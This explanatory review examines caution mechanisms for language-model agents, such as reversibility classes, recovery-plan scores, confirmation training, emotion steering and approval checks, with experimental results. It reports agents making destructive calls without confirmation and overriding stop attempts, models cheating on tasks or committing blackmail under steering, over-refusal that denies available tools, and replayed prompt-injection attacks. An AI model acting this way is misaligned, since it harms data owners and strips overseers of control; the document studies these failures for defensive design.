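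## How would a caution signal work in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that read files, send messages or change databases. For such an agent, speed is the number and scope of the changes it makes between checks, and distance from harm is the number of steps left before an effect that nobody can undo.

Suppose an agent has to delete 10,000 outdated customer records but has picked the wrong ones. If it deletes 40 per second and a person takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, it destroys 1,200 records, which is its stopping distance. If it pauses for a check after every 50 records, it destroys only 50, as long as the first check reveals the mistake.

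Smaller batches are safer but need more checks. Let p be the chance that the agent has picked the wrong records, k the minutes each check takes, and h the minutes it takes to reconstruct one lost record. If a check always reveals the mistake, deleting N records in batches of b has an expected cost of about

(1 − p) × k × N/b + p × h × b

The first term is the time spent on checks when nothing is wrong, and the second is the damage from one bad batch. The total is lowest at

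b = √((1 − p)kN ÷ (ph))

With p = 0.1, one-minute checks and 10 minutes to reconstruct each record, the best batch size is about 95 records. The expected time lost is then about 190 minutes, compared with 10,000 minutes for deleting everything at once. If a backup cuts the reconstruction time to 6 seconds per record, the best batch size grows to about 949. The agent should halve its batch size when the loss per record quadruples, just as the dock robot, under a penalty on speed squared, halved its speed when the danger quadrupled.

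An agent can also slow down before it changes anything. For example, it can do a dry run, which lists the records a command would delete without deleting them. It can also make a backup or ask the owner of the data to confirm. Checking the current state first also prevents repeated actions. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

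Longer reasoning counts as slowing down only if it changes the action.

Distance is harder to carry over from robots to language-model agents. A robot has to cross the floor to reach the edge, but an agent with permission to delete records can delete them in its first step. Engineers therefore have to create the distance themselves, for example by sending deleted records to a recycle bin for 30 days or withholding the delete permission until a backup exists.

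### Five classes of action

To slow down in the right places, the agent or a program that supervises it needs a grade for each action before it happens. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can restore the exact earlier state | act, then notify |
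| R2, compensable | a known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | another person or an outside process has to help, or the effort has no limit | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nobody can restore or compensate | never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the program classifies it by the worst one. A tool that the program doesn't recognise gets R4. A tool can get a lower class for some requests, such as a preview of a file edit, but only if a rule describes the harmless form exactly. A database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, doesn't automatically get a lower class, because it can call functions that change data.

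The program checks the class before each call. In the version Waghmare and Sufi tested, it asks a person about anything classed R2 or higher and leaves the rest to the agent's ordinary permissions.

### Deleting records with and without a backup

By these criteria, the same delete command can fall into three different classes:

| Situation | Class | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| There is no backup | R4 | never delete alone |
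| There is a nightly backup that only an administrator can restore | R3 | ask every time |
| The agent has saved the records, confirmed the copy and can write them back | R1 | delete, then notify |
| The agent tried to save the records, but the copy failed | R4 | never delete alone |
| The agent has a good copy, but each deletion also emails the customer | R4 | never delete alone |

To get R1 in the third row, the company has to declare in advance what the agent will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The program then requires confirmation of the copy before the call, but it doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. For example, a copy of the customer table is incomplete if deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders.

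An untested backup is a weak reason to let the agent act alone, because restoring data can fail in unexpected ways. Waghmare and Sufi tried several recoveries in SQLite, a small database system. The tool they tested makes each change permanent before it returns, so the database's undo command, ROLLBACK, had no effect afterwards. When they saved the old values first, they could restore a changed row, even if someone had since edited another row. If someone had edited the same row, their program kept the newer value. They tried only two examples of each situation and did not test deleted rows.

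Cruder recovery methods destroyed other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi replaced a whole file with its saved copy, they erased every later edit. When they removed a table the agent had created, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but they had deleted a row that someone had added to the table. Restoring last night's backup of the customer database could also erase today's orders. A test of a backup should therefore check that the deleted records return and that newer ones survive.

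### A score with a recovery plan

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each proposed action a score from 0 to 1 and try to produce a plan for undoing it. A person first writes a list of which tools undo which others, and how well. Before each change, the program searches this list for a sequence of undo steps and scores each step:

| Relation between the action and its undo step | Score |
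|---|---|
| exact inverse | w |
| inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| compensation with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| the action uses something up for good | 0 |
| the action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the list writer's confidence in the entry. Suppose w is 0.95 and an agent can cancel a booking for a fee that the writer counts as a 10% loss. The score is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A whole plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so if the agent also sends an email that nobody can recall, the plan's score falls to zero. In the main experiment, the program blocked any change that had no complete plan or scored below 0.80. It can also ask the user to confirm the change, or only log it.

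The plan is useful because an engineer can read it and spot a missing step. But the program doesn't test the plan, so a high score means only that the list contains a way to undo the agent's actions. The score also ignores speed, so deleting one record scores the same as deleting 10,000. Scoring a plan by its weakest step also hides accumulated risk. A plan with ten steps at 0.81 scores 0.81, but if these were independent chances of success, the agent could undo all ten only 12% of the time.

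Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. These are the average task rewards, out of 1, for four of the models:

| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no check | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
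| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Across the three domains, the average reward rose in only 8 of 18 comparisons. The four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, while the stronger ones got worse. In the shop tasks, the program often blocked returns and exchanges, even though the customer may have requested them.

Even the gains may have little to do with recovery plans. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues left only exact inverses in the list. The airline has none, so the program refused nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes can do better by making hardly any. The rewards also don't measure harm, so we can't tell from the experiment how many irreversible mistakes POLAR prevented.

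### Saving the irreversible steps for last

*Revisable by Design* is about users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts the agent's actions into four classes: actions that change nothing, reversible actions, compensable actions, and irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup.

Suppose an agent is planning a party and the user moves the date. The agent can ignore a list of venues it has read and delete a draft programme it has written. If it has already sent invitations, it has to send a correction, however well it plans. If it has made a payment that nobody can refund, it can't fully satisfy the new request at all. The paper calls this the *Irreversibility Cost Principle*. The principle follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so its main use is to show engineers what they can change. They can add a cancel function to a tool, or have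 the agent finish the reversible work before it sends or pays for anything.

The second remedy is a good example of slowing down. The agent can draft and search at full speed because nothing is final until the last few steps, and a person has until then to spot a mistake.

The paper also scores whole tasks by the share of the agent's tools that are reversible or change nothing. An engineer can calculate this *reversibility ratio* before the agent starts. The ratio is rough because it counts tools instead of calls. With four harmless tools and one for deleting, it is 0.8 whether the agent deletes once or a thousand times. The paper uses the ratio to derive a minimum number of irreversible actions for a task of a given length, but this minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

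When a user changes the request, the paper's algorithm goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the change, undoes what it can and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. This reduces the damage from a change of mind, but it doesn't make the agent more careful beforehand.

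### Training an agent to ask first

The reversibility classes and POLAR are run-time checks. Like a robot's safety filter, they can block a bad action, but they don't make the agent itself more careful, as a training penalty is meant to. Calibrated Collective Oversight falls between run-time checks and training penalties, because it uses a penalty to choose among the agent's proposals without retraining the agent.

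Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models in a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. A label marks each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Before taking a destructive action, the agent has to propose it and wait for the user to agree. A program then replays the agent's tool calls and checks them against the labels, so nobody has to judge the runs by hand.

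Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and completed 53% of the tasks. After training on correct examples, it completed 99%, and one version made no such calls. The researchers then moved the trained models to a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, where the destructive actions were buying, cancelling and refunding:

| Training | Shop tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation |
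|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Correct examples, with effects written into the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Correct examples, plus lessons in declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct examples, continued for 300 more steps | 83.7% | 24 |
| The same 300 steps, plus lowering the probability of bad actions | 62.9% | 16 |
| The same 300 steps, plus preferring good actions to bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

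Training made the model better at its job but less careful when it had to buy an item. Versions trained only on examples each paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 buying tasks. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. Adding the tools' effects to their descriptions and renaming some of the office tools helped only slightly.

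The training methods in the last two rows are the closest to a caution penalty, because they also discourage specific mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych's conclusion that such negative examples add nothing is right for task success, but unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 5 with the preference method. Some of that drop may be due to inactivity, since this model also made fewer unnecessary calls and completed fewer tasks.

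The experiment is also a weak test of a penalty for irreversible harm. At most 400 of its 7,580 pairs of good and bad actions were about skipping a confirmation. Many of the others discouraged harmless waste, such as reading the same email twice. One of these lessons clearly backfired. The models learned not to handle items one at a time when a single call could handle them all, and after the training that lowers the probability of bad actions, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. Li and Shi's penalty for destructive commands, which cut violations while keeping the success rate similar, applied to mistakes the agent itself made during training. That may be a better approach, although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

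### A penalty told as a story

Mopgar (2026), in *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, objects that a number records the size of a loss but not what the loss means, and proposes giving the agent a story about its past mistakes instead. After each irreversible loss, a language model writes a first-person account of it, which the program includes in every later prompt. Before each response, the agent must name the worst outcome it can imagine and rate its dread as low, medium, high or extreme.

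In the main comparison, three trading agents had each lost $8,000 and then $30,000. The first agent's prompt contained only the losses and numerical penalties, the second's contained a factual description, and the third's came from the full method. All three then considered a risky trade and a moderate one. Mopgar reports that agents given a story correctly took the moderate trade 90% to 100% of the time, while agents given only numbers refused too much in 90% of cases.

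Mopgar describes the agent with numbers as "RL-style", but nobody trained it on the penalties, so this isn't a comparison with reinforcement learning. Without that training, reading "penalty: −0.30" doesn't establish how much the penalty should count. The agent with the story also had to reflect on the risks before answering, so the reflection may explain the difference instead of the story. The samples are also small, with ten repetitions in the statistical tests. Still, the results suggest that a bare number in a prompt is a poor way to make a language model cautious.

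### Turning up fear inside a model

A language model may already have something like a danger signal. It represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as fear can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. In a method called *steering*, researchers add this direction to these numbers while the model runs and see whether it behaves differently.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over each set of stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a direction for each one. To check that these directions respond to meaning, they varied the dose in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my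 back pain". The activity along the directions changed with the dose, although the wording barely changed. A caution signal needs similar sensitivity, because a command to delete 10 files and a command to delete 10,000 may differ only in the number.

Steering also changed what the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity on a scale like the one used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They report that emotion directions also affect how often the model commits blackmail or cheats on a task to get a higher score. According to *The Method Actors*, a commentary on the paper, adding "desperation" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. So an unpleasant emotion doesn't necessarily make a model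 more careful, and desperation seems to make it less careful.

Finding a direction doesn't guarantee that steering with it will work. An informal test, *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?*, found a clear fear direction in every layer of a small, old model. Adding it had no coherent effect on behaviour, and subtracting it made the model produce nonsense.

The most direct evidence on caution comes from *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), which used a model to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe to enter after an earthquake. Without intervention, the model labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe, and it never gave that label to a safe or partly usable building. Zhou then found a fear direction using emotional pictures that showed no damaged buildings. Adding this direction raised the number of unsafe buildings labelled correctly to 28, while subtracting it made the model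 stop using the label altogether. A random direction and a happiness direction had no significant effect.

Zhou then found that the model had started to give warnings on weaker evidence. Its ability to tell safe buildings from unsafe ones, measured on a standard scale called d′, had fallen from 1.52 to 1.03. The published figures imply that it gave false warnings for 10 of the 28 safe buildings, up from none. With the same number of false warnings but its original d′, it could have recognised about 88% of the unsafe buildings instead of 76%. These estimates are rough because there were only 65 buildings, but they suggest that lowering the threshold for warnings might have worked better than adding fear.

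Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile, since a needless inspection is much less serious than a collapse. But with a lower threshold, an agent that deletes records would ask more often about harmless deletions as well as harmful ones. Zhou's model only labels buildings, so the experiment doesn't show whether fear would make an agent take smaller steps or make a backup.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to a fictional character or the user, and that successful steering doesn't prove the fear is the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that the directions don't persistently track the emotions of any one character, and stress that their results don't imply the model feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) look for two functions instead of feelings, arguing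 that an emotion has to interpret a situation in context and then reorganise how the whole system responds to it.

Whether or not models have emotions, a fear signal would have to depend on what the agent is about to do to work as a caution signal. It might activate while the agent is only reading a message from a user terrified of losing family photographs, but not when the agent receives a short, calm command to erase them. Engineers could test the signal by comparing its activity across actions already classified by how reversible they are.

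*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) proposes storing a model's emotional activity from past events and adding it back in similar situations. It argues that an agent with command-line access would then test more and release changes more slowly after a bad experience. It also warns that a biased set of experiences could bias an agent's judgement. An agent trained to keep such a signal low could learn to avoid the signal instead of the danger.

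### When the agent loses its instructions

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe how an agent can lose a safety instruction without any attacker being involved. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the surrounding program replaces older text with a summary. The summary can silently omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then carried out destructive actions, ignored limits the user had set and resisted attempts to stop them.

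A better-worded instruction would not have helped once the summary left it out. A dread story like Mopgar's would survive only if the program added the full story to every prompt. Caution learned in training would survive the summary, but the shop experiment suggests it might not apply to unfamiliar tools.

A check outside the conversation is the most promising remedy for these incidents. It would still classify an unrecoverable deletion as R4 and hold it for approval, regardless of what the agent had forgotten. The check must be able to block the call, because an agent that resists being stopped may ignore a request to pause.

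But reversibility classes alone could miss some damage. If each deletion only moves a file to a recycle bin, it can count as R1, and the program may allow thousands in a row. The owner could recover all the files, but only by noticing in time. Neither the classes nor POLAR's score measures the agent's speed, so the program would also need to count changes and ask for confirmation after, say, the first 50.

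### Too many questions

People who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi measured how many requests different rules would produce by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some of the other runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of them:

| Rule for asking | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions held for approval |
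|---|---|---|
| Only for the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| For every action that writes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By class, with extra checks once the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The third rule did better because it treats a visit to a website as a possible way to leak data. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the third rule also catches only 18. The rule doesn't reduce the number of approval requests, which is about 1.6 per run. An agent with 50 tasks a day would make about 79 requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a person who approves everything without looking will see nothing go wrong for almost two weeks on average.

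Even careful people take shortcuts when they review an AI's work. In his review of tool ratings, Sufi approved 139 of the AI's proposals in batches. At least one was wrong, because the AI had overlooked that a supposedly harmless tool could write to a file.

Engineers can reduce the number of requests an agent makes by making more actions restorable, but in the replay this removed only one request from the ordinary runs. It also removed 14 from the runs with attacks, since an attacker's change to a file can be as easy to undo as anyone else's. A more promising option is for the agent to ask once about a whole plan, with a list of what it will delete and a limit on the number of records. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar approach, a pre-approved budget for R2 actions. The replay can't show whether people would read such requests more carefully, because nobody had to answer them.

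Automating the approval can defeat its purpose. One version of POLAR searches the user's recent messages for a word of agreement and allows the action if it finds one. Kang and colleagues haven't validated this version and warn that it may misread negative answers, especially in other languages.

### Too many refusals

An agent can also become cautious in a useless way. Kovalenko and Redchych first trained their model on data that included widely used public examples, some containing phrases such as "I don't have access to a tool". Its accuracy on a separate test of tool use fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, even though its results in the office had looked almost perfect. In one part of the test, it failed to make a call in 374 of 400 cases, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have the tool it had just been given. Removing the refusals from the training examples raised accuracy to 84.8%.

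Safety tests can hide this problem when they don't measure whether the agent also does its job. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and found that the field relies heavily on such tests. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks for different risks, and the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A good score for avoiding one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be careful with a database.

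### Wrong labels

Every scheme in this family depends on accurate labels. Many tools already have simple ones, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools and compared the results with their draft ratings. The two differed for 118 tools. The supplier's marks would have let the agent act without approval for 20 tools where the draft rating required it, and would have required approval for 41 tools where the draft rating did not.

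The draft ratings can be wrong as well. They assign R1 to saving a version of a project in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, because Git has a command that undoes the save. When Waghmare and Sufi used that command halfway through merging two versions, it restored the files but not the record of the unfinished merge.

Treating unknown tools as irreversible protects against missing labels but leads to more requests. It doesn't protect against incomplete labels. If POLAR's list includes a way to undo an action but omits the email that the action sends, the program may give the action a high score. Engineers can find some of these errors by running each action and its supposed undo on a copy of the system and comparing the copy's state before and after. A copy with no real customers can't show who would have read the email, so a person still has to label effects that leave the system.
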